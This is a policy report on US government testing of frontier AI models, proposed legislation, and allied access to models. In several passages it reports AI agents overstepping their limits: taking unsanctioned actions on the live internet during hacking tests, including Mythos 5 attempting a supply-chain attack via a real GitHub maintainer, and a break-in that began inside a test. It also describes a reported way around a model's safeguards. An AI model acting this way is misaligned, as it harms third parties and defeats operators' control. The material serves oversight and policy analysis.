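The agencies define an "SI control incident" as a significant action that an agent takes without being instructed to and that compromises its operator's controls. *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (National Law Review, 2026) explains that stealing a file does not count if an attacker tricked the agent into it, because the agent was following an instruction. The distinction helps with diagnosis because an ordinary security fix might stop the attacker but would not stop an agent that steals files without being told to.

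The guidance is also relevant to how tests are scored. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies evaluations of agents, told the Associated Press that older methods check only the final answer and can miss a serious mistake made along the way. For example, an agent could break into a real company while completing a hacking task on a practice machine, and a benchmark that recorded only completed tasks would count this as a success. It is not publicly known whether the NSA's benchmark records what agents do during a task.

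An isolated classified network gives some protection, but the NSA has also tested models on its own working systems, where an agent that exceeded its instructions could do damage without leaving them.

The agencies asked developers to report control incidents and near-misses to both CAISI and the NSA's centre. This gives the NSA another source of information about unreleased models besides the framework. Developers can decline, but they must still report cybersecurity incidents to CISA where the law requires it.

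### What CAISI still publishes

CAISI still publishes some material, as the October guidance shows. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, the guidance drew on CAISI's experience running secure tests of frontier models. The centre can therefore publish general lessons from its tests, though its assessments of particular models remain unpublished.

Some findings about models can reach the public through a partner. In late October, Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark it developed with CAISI, which has 600 questions on chemistry that someone could use for good or harm. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which were generally about 50% accurate, while the best reached about 67%, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Models usually answered a question even when they recognised it as potentially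 dangerous.

These scores do not show how much a model would help someone make a chemical weapon, but Scale was able to publish them while withholding the data so that developers could not train models on it.

In July, CAISI's parent agency, NIST, launched a testbed that uses the same method, grading models on data that developers have not seen (Kelley, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, 2026). A few weeks earlier, officials had stopped CAISI from publishing the results of another evaluation programme.

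### Who runs CAISI, and with how much money

CAISI has had no permanent director since Chris Fall left in July. The head of NIST is also its acting director. Reports on who else directs its work differ:

| | The Information, 12 October | Associated Press, 8 November |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The White House plans to move three senior CAISI officials there | The White House or others in government asked CAISI officials to report informally to a White House office |
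| Whom they report to | Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser | An office that the article does not name |
| Source | An unnamed White House official | Two unnamed former officials |

The two reports probably describe the same change at different stages, but neither is based on a public order. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relays The Information's account, cites a senior Commerce Department official as saying that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited Cairncross and Kratsios to help manage CAISI about six months earlier, in roughly April. If so, Cairncross may already have been helping to run the centre when he told it to stop publishing.

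The White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The concern is reasonable, since warnings about a dangerous model are of little use if they reach decision-makers late. Some people also think that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more prominence and money. Critics fear that officials could soften CAISI's findings to please the industry.

The best protection against this would be for CAISI to publish its assessments regularly. Outsiders could then compare them with the developers' own results and notice if the centre started leaving out bad news. While the reports stay secret, moving the staff to the White House makes interference easier, and nobody outside could tell whether it had happened.

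CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Over that time it went from no agreements with developers to five. The Associated Press puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, which implies a British budget of roughly $80 million a year.

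Kratsios told a House committee in July that CAISI could use more resources, partly because companies pay testers far more than the government does. He wants specialists to join for limited "tours of duty". These would make recruitment easier, but testers who expect to return to the industry may hesitate to offend a future employer. Testers who leave after two years also take much of what they have learned with them.

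### What Congress might change

A bill from Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would write CAISI into law and provide $20 million a year. The House science committee approved it unanimously in June. Obernolte thinks the centre will eventually need about $100 million a year. He proposed an amendment to that effect but withdrew it because nobody could yet say exactly how much it would need. A legal mandate may matter as much as the money, since officials have renamed the centre twice in sixteen months and changed what it may publish without asking Congress.

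Other proposals would go much further:

| Proposal | Who would do the work | Main change | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obernolte's CAISI bill (H.R. 9363) | CAISI | A legal basis and $20 million a year | Approved by committee in June |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Department of Homeland Security | Power to order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident | Introduced 23 July |
| American AI Security Act | NSA | Compulsory review before release | Introduced 10 November |
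| Anthropic's draft | Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | Compulsory reviews, with a judge deciding whether to stop a model | Private draft, shared with members of Congress |

The American AI Security Act, from Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler, would come closest to making the present framework compulsory. Developers would have to give the NSA each covered model before release or after a substantial change, along with information about its training, safety tests and planned use. The NSA would check whether the model poses cyber dangers or could help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

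A developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. The law's strength would therefore depend on how many reviews the NSA's staff could finish in time. If developers submitted five new or modified models a month and the agency could review two, the other three would eventually come out without a completed review, much as they can today. The NSA would also have to write recommendations that people without clearances could read and follow.

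Gottheimer argues that outside testers cannot replace the government because they lack capacity and security clearances. Anthropic's draft relies on outside testers for the regular reviews. These testers would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finding an imminent risk of a kind the bill lists. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, but only if officials could foresee it soon causing more than $1 billion of damage, or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control.

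Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that no other agency could suspend a model under Anthropic's draft. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this rule after its disputes with the Pentagon and its trouble with export controls in June. A judge would still be a useful check on officials who wanted to punish a company. But proving to a court that a disaster is likely could take too long to stop a fast-moving cyber threat, especially if the best evidence is classified.

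The Kill Switch Act deals with what happens after something goes wrong. It excludes incidents during red-teaming and other structured tests, and covers only systems that companies offer to others. It might therefore not cover the Hugging Face break-in, which began inside a test, involved an unreleased model, and came to light two days before the bill was introduced. Ted Lieu, one of the bill's sponsors, is also drafting a bill on testing, auditing and disclosure, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

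The November elections improved the prospects for such laws. Democrats will control both chambers from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Overriding a Trump veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted, so even a united Democratic party would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports interest in frontier-model safety in both parties, but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain.

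Committees can act sooner than that, because from January Democratic chairs will be able to demand documents and call officials to testify without the president's signature. They could ask for the framework, the number of models the NSA has tested, and CAISI's unpublished assessments, though they may have to read some of the answers in secret.

### What is known about the framework

| Subject | Official statements | Press and expert reports | Undisclosed |
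|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | The White House said on 3 August that the framework was complete | An unnamed official said talks on next steps were under way | The document and the start date |
| The benchmark | Trump ordered a classified test of cyber capabilities | The White House released no metrics, according to Wang | The tasks, metrics and threshold |
| Developers | Taking part is voluntary; the NSA wants access to "all" models | The NSA's deputy director did not name participants, according to DiMolfetta | Which companies take part |
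| Covered models | The government may have up to 30 days of early access | No model publicly identified | Whether there are any, and how many |
| Trusted partners | The government and the developer choose them together | No established criteria, according to the Federation of American Scientists | Who they are and why officials chose them |
| CAISI's part | The order gives NIST a consulting role but does not name CAISI | CAISI has a role in the framework, according to CNA | What it does and what it has found |
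| Results | The government shares assessments with developers "as appropriate" | None published | Scores, and whether any release has changed because of them |

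## 2024 to 2026: what foreign governments can and cannot get

Foreign governments can get many of the same models as US agencies, because developers mostly decide whom to give them to. They are much less likely to get the secret questions US agencies have written, or the detailed results. Britain has tested several of the most capable American models, some with their safeguards off. But it has no legal right to any of them, and the US government interfered with foreign access in June and again in September 2026.

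### Six kinds of access

"Access" can mean six different things, each with its own barriers:

- The model before its release. The developer chooses who gets it, but a US export order can overrule that choice and a White House request can influence it.
- A reduced-safeguard version. The barriers are the same, though developers have more reason to be careful, because a thief could do more damage with it.
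- A copy on a secret network. The network's owner decides who may use it, but a country shut out of the American networks can build its own and ask the developer for a copy.
- The secret test questions. Clearance and need-to-know rules apply, as does NOFORN if officials have added that marking. Questions that contain nuclear-weapons secrets also come under the law on Restricted Data.
- The results. The same secrecy rules cover results that would reveal classified information. A foreign government can still run its own tests.
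- A say in who gets the model early. Under Executive Order 14409, the US government and the developer choose the trusted partners together. Section 3 of the order gives foreign governments no role.

A classified report can still be shared with allies. Officials can mark a secret report as releasable to Britain, or to all the Five Eyes intelligence partners (the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), instead of marking it NOFORN (not releasable to foreign nationals). The marking the NSA puts on its benchmark documents is not public.

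Sending a copy of a model abroad also raises export control questions. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that extended export controls to model weights, but the Trump administration adopted a policy of not enforcing it, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A developer installing a model on an ally's secret network would therefore have faced little risk of enforcement under that rule.

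### What Britain has tested

In April 2024, the British and American AI safety institutes signed a memorandum of understanding. They agreed to test advanced models together, share research and access to models, and exchange staff, according to a summary by AISI, the British institute. Later that year they jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Britain therefore got unreleased models at about the same time as the American civilian testers. NNSA was running its secret nuclear tests of Claude during the same months, but the published joint work did not cover nuclear weapons.

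The two institutes were still working together in July 2026, when the British one published their joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. They found that it trailed the leading American closed models in cyber capability. White House officials had told CAISI in June to stop publishing its assessments, so CAISI might not have published this finding itself.

UK AISI has also tested the models that worried American officials most. In April 2026 it evaluated Claude Mythos Preview and found a significant improvement in multi-step simulated attacks. Technology Secretary Liz Kendall said the results had made other countries keen to learn from the institute, as Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reports.

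By late July the institute was testing Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, quotes the institute's technical paper on the tests, which counts 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet in 122 attempts at two hacking challenges. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 opened an account on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and contacted the maintainer of a real project as part of an attempted supply-chain attack, which reaches its target through software the target relies on. The attempts failed, and the institute knew of no harm.

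The best evidence of Britain's access came on 1 December, when UK AISI published its tests of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. UK AISI had disabled safeguards on both models. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that each model started on a computer connected to the network, but without a password for the company's Windows systems. It had to recover the scrambled form of the administrator's password for the research department without being told how.

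Both models succeeded in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time:

| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Median time | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | $429 | $168 |

The newer model was therefore almost three times as fast and cost about 60% less. The network had automated protection but no human defenders, and some Windows security features were off. A misconfigured router also let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. These flaws make the test a poor guide to how the models would do against a well-defended company, but they don't affect what it shows about British access.

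OpenAI confirmed that the institute had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. Britain therefore had an unreleased model and a version without safeguards, the first two kinds of access on the list. It also published the results, including the cost of a successful attack. The NSA may have tested the same models on harder or more sensitive tasks, but keeping the models' scores secret hides less now that Britain's are public.

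### What Britain's security agencies add

In February 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and told it to concentrate on security risks and crime. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* lists the institute's partners. They include:

- the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence, which helps assess the risks of frontier models;
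- the Home Office, which works with it on criminal misuse;
- the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises the country on defending computers.

The NCSC is part of GCHQ, the British signals-intelligence agency and the NSA's closest foreign counterpart. It helped review the security design of the Zero Energy network, which made the test more realistic than one designed only by AI researchers. The prime minister saw the findings before the public did. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own, but he warned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably defeat any well-protected network.

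Britain has also used frontier AI to look for weaknesses in its own systems, as the NSA did with Mythos Preview. The UK government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a joint centre where the NCSC and the science department explore how to use such models in cyber defence. AI Minister Kanishka Narayan said in October that two government pilots had found more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. He did not say how many were serious.

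British agencies may also run secret tests, since GCHQ has the clearances and networks for them. It is not publicly known whether GCHQ has a copy of an American frontier model on one of its own secret networks.

### Nuclear secrets and the 1958 agreement

The United States can legally share some nuclear-weapons secrets with Britain. Under section 144 of the Atomic Energy Act, the president may authorise agencies to share Restricted Data with another country if the two governments have a suitable agreement. The conditions are strictest for weapon design, which agencies may share only with a country that has made "substantial progress in the development of atomic weapons". In practice, this limits such sharing to countries that already have them.

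Britain and the United States signed their Mutual Defence Agreement in July 1958, a day after Congress's amendments to the Act made it possible. It lets them exchange secret information for purposes that include:

- making defence plans and training people to use nuclear weapons or defend against them;
- judging what potential enemies could do with such weapons;
- improving the receiving country's ability to design and make its own weapons.

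Britain must protect what it receives and may not pass it to a third country without American consent. In 2024 the two governments removed the expiry date from the part of the agreement that had required renewal.

AI tests fit the agreement imperfectly because it was not written for them. For example, suppose NNSA finds that a model correctly explains a secret step in making a weapon. If a hostile state could use the model to improve its weapons, the finding might help Britain judge that state's capabilities, which is one of the permitted purposes. The argument is weaker if the worry is a terrorist group with no weapons. The third purpose is unlikely to apply, because the finding would do little to improve Britain's own warheads.

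The agreement may therefore give NNSA a legal way to share some results, but this doesn't show that NNSA has used it. Anthropic's public accounts of the NNSA tests do not mention Britain. NNSA would also have to be willing to share the results, because the agreement lets each government decide whether passing on particular design secrets is necessary.

Britain may not need NNSA's questions. Its Atomic Weapons Establishment designs and maintains the country's warheads, so it employs cleared scientists who know many of the right answers. They could write their own questions, put them to a model on a British secret network and grade the replies. The posts that UK AISI lists on its website cover cyber, chemical and biological risks but not nuclear ones, though a secret nuclear test would not appear there.

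### June 2026: the order against foreign nationals

In early June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against use for hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had some of those safeguards lifted and went to fewer customers. Before the release, UK AISI, the US government and private testers had helped red-team Fable 5's safeguards.

At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department order to suspend all foreign nationals' access to both versions. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including the company's own employees. Anthropic could not separate users by nationality at such short notice, so it disabled both versions for everyone. Its other models were unaffected.

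Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. By its account, the method amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws in it. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor flaws that were already known and that other public models could also find. Officials had given the company only verbal evidence, so outsiders cannot judge whether the officials had seen something worse. Anthropic agreed that government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a fair and transparent process set out in law.

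#### The legal basis

The order was an "is-informed letter", which the Commerce Department uses to tell one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Mayer Brown explains that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick relied on a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 on emerging technologies essential to national security, and on a rule about exports that military-intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia, might obtain.

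*U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026) reports that the letter cited the danger that Chinese or Russian military intelligence would exploit the models. But the letter applied to every foreign national. Mayer Brown calls this unprecedented, because the military-intelligence rule is tied to specific countries.

The government also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although the department had published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its sponsors thought the department lacked this power. In the government's favour, a model that can write a working attack gives a foreign user more than ordinary online software does, and Mayer Brown accepts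 that public reports of the models' abilities gave officials a factual basis for concern. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) also called the use of export law unprecedented. The Congressional Research Service compares covered frontier models with lasers and sensors, whose export the United States and other countries control together under the Wassenaar Arrangement. In June the United States acted alone against the citizens of its partners in that agreement.

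#### How the models came back

On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter that exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic described the partners as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The letter did not exempt anyone from the rule on Fable 5, so for a few days Anthropic's foreign staff could legally use Mythos 5 but not Fable 5, the version with more safeguards.

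The department ended the order on 30 June, 18 days after it began, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*.

#### What it did to testers and staff

According to Anthropic, the order made no exception for allied governments. It treated a British tester who had spent weeks attacking Fable 5's safeguards at the company's request like any other foreigner. The exemption of 26 June probably didn't help UK AISI, because the partners it covered were American. UK AISI could still test Anthropic's older models and other companies' models, and it was using Mythos 5 within four weeks of the order's end.

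Anthropic's foreign employees lost access to one of the company's products for two weeks. They may have included people who worked on the safeguards that worried the government. The order restricted access by nationality, much as NOFORN does, but it applied to a commercial product that the public had been using days earlier. Some NSA analysts also lost access to Mythos 5, although the order did not target them.

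The European Commission responded that security was a shared problem and that the measures should not discriminate against partners, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, which relays a *Financial Times* report.

### September 2026: the White House asks to go first

On 1 September, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 only to vetted American organisations. UK AISI did not get it, the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Around the same time, the institute tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1.

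Some British officials suspected that Washington had asked Anthropic to hold the model back. Anthropic declined to comment, though it had said it was working with the US government to widen access at home and abroad. On 24 September, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until US agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The request makes the suspicion more plausible, but no one has publicly confirmed that it covered Mythos 5.1.

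Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* reports a senior American official as saying that the government wanted to secure its own systems first and that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model". Britain's early test of GPT-6 Astra seems to conflict with that policy, unless US agencies had already finished with the model.

There is a reasonable case for letting American agencies test models first. Each additional organisation with an unprotected model is another place from which someone could steal it, and UK AISI's tests had reached the live internet in July. But excluding British testers also disadvantages Americans. Red-teamers from both governments found weaknesses that led Anthropic to improve the safeguards on models that Americans use too.

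Even a short delay can end pre-release testing. If a developer finishes a model three weeks before its release and US agencies take 20 days, the British have one day left to test it. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* notes that both companies launched new models on 22 September, two days before the Politico report.

#### Britain gets access back

On 12 October, Narayan announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He credited a summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together. The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that he didn't name all the models and that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access, so it is unclear whether Anthropic had supplied Mythos 5.1.

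Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, put the interruption at 17 days. That is the time between the Politico report and the first press report of the reversal on 11 October, so the restriction may have begun earlier. Britain had been without Mythos 5.1 for 40 days by 11 October.

The White House had made a request, which the two companies could legally have refused. Britain could not have forced them to share their models either, because UK AISI cannot compel access without new legislation. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to develop work that depends less on early access, such as methods for verifying what AI systems are doing. Narayan said that a country relying on foreign technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". The Cabinet Office had already ordered an urgent assessment of the risks of losing access.

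#### What no government can withhold

Open-weight models limit how long any exclusion matters. A foreign government can download one, put it on its own secret network, remove its safeguards and test it without telling anyone. UK AISI found that two recent Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

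GPT-6 Astra was released in September 2026, and at the same pace open models would match it between January and April 2027. The NCSC's Haigh also expects this during 2027. A government that Washington shuts out could then study the same capability. Attackers could also use it by then, so early access is mainly useful for the months of warning it gives.

### The European Union: a legal power to evaluate

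Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, so the European Union does not have to rely entirely on developers' goodwill. Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate a model if the developer's documents are not enough to show whether it complies with the law, or to investigate systemic risks, which are large-scale dangers from the most capable models.

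The Commission can demand access to a model through the interface that ordinary software developers use, or by other technical means, including access to source code. It must give its reasons and set a deadline, and it can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If an evaluation reveals a serious risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce it, or to restrict or withdraw the model.

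UK AISI has none of these powers, but it has three years' experience of testing frontier models. The Commission's power was only four months old in December 2026, and it is unclear whether the Commission has used it.

#### What the power reaches

The power applies to models on the European market. On a plain reading, the Commission cannot use it to test a model that the developer is still building, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes research and development before a model reaches the market. But a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the Act's condition for systemic risk, and the developer can learn this during training. The Commission may therefore know that a powerful model exists before it can test it.

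A reduced-safeguard version is a harder case when a developer gives it only to American organisations and sells a protected version in Europe, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1. The Commission could argue that both are the same underlying model and that it cannot judge the risk without switching off the safeguards. The developer could reply that the reduced-safeguard version is not on the European market. The Act's reference to "appropriate technical means" gives the Commission some support but does not settle the argument. The accompanying code of practice also calls for developers to give outside evaluators appropriate access, but it does not specify what that access should include.

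The Commission's power does not extend to the NSA's questions, NNSA's results or a copy of Claude on a classified US network. The Act binds developers, not the US government, and it exempts AI systems that serve only military, defence or national-security purposes. A developer could perhaps hand over unclassified results it had received from a US agency, but not classified information it had never seen.

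A repeat of the June order could also put a company under conflicting obligations, if the Commission demanded access to a model for its European experts while US law forbade giving any foreigner access without a licence. The company could apply for a licence, withdraw the model from Europe, or risk a penalty from either the Commission or the US government. In June, Anthropic withdrew the models everywhere, which would have left the Commission with nothing to test.

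### What the Five Eyes partners share

The Five Eyes partnership grew out of a 1946 agreement between Britain and the United States on sharing signals intelligence. The NSA and GCHQ are its largest members, so it would be a natural route for sharing secret results from the NSA's cyber benchmark. Canada, Australia and New Zealand could also receive the results if the NSA marked them releasable to all five partners.

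There is little public evidence of what the five partner governments share about AI models. In June 2026, they jointly warned that frontier AI could speed up both cyberattacks and cyber defence, according to Defense One. They could have reached that view from published research, so the warning does not show that the NSA gave the others a model, a score or a test question.

Britain's civilian institute announced a partnership with the Canadian AI Safety Institute in 2024 and an agreement with the Australian one in May 2026 to share research findings and work on better evaluations. It lists no similar agreement with New Zealand. The institutes can share test methods fairly easily this way, but they would normally need the developer's consent to pass on an unreleased model.

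The partners also differ in their access to nuclear secrets. US law allows Britain to receive weapon-design information, but not Canada, Australia or New Zealand, because they have no nuclear weapons. Those three countries could receive some other kinds of Restricted Data under suitable agreements, but not the answers to the most sensitive questions in a weapon-design test.

### The six kinds of access compared

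"Unknown" means that the public record does not settle the matter:

| Kind of access | United States | United Kingdom | Other Five Eyes members | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model before release | Yes, if the developer agrees | Often, if the developer agrees; not Mythos 5.1 at its launch | Unknown | No clear right to test it; voluntary access unknown |
| Reduced-safeguard version | Yes, if the developer agrees | Yes, from Anthropic and OpenAI | Unknown | Perhaps, for a model on its market; use of the power unknown |
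| Copy on a secret network | Yes, at NNSA and its laboratories | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown; no power over US networks |
| Secret US test questions | Yes, for cleared staff who need them | Sharing is legally possible; whether it happens is unknown | Cyber: possible but unknown. Weapon design: barred by US law | No right to them; any sharing unknown |
| Results | Yes, within secrecy rules | Its own and joint results; secret US results unknown | Published results; anything more unknown | Published results and any from its own evaluations; secret US results unknown |
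| Say in who gets a model early | Yes, together with the developer | No formal role; can lobby | No formal role; informal influence unknown | No formal role; can restrict a model on its own market |
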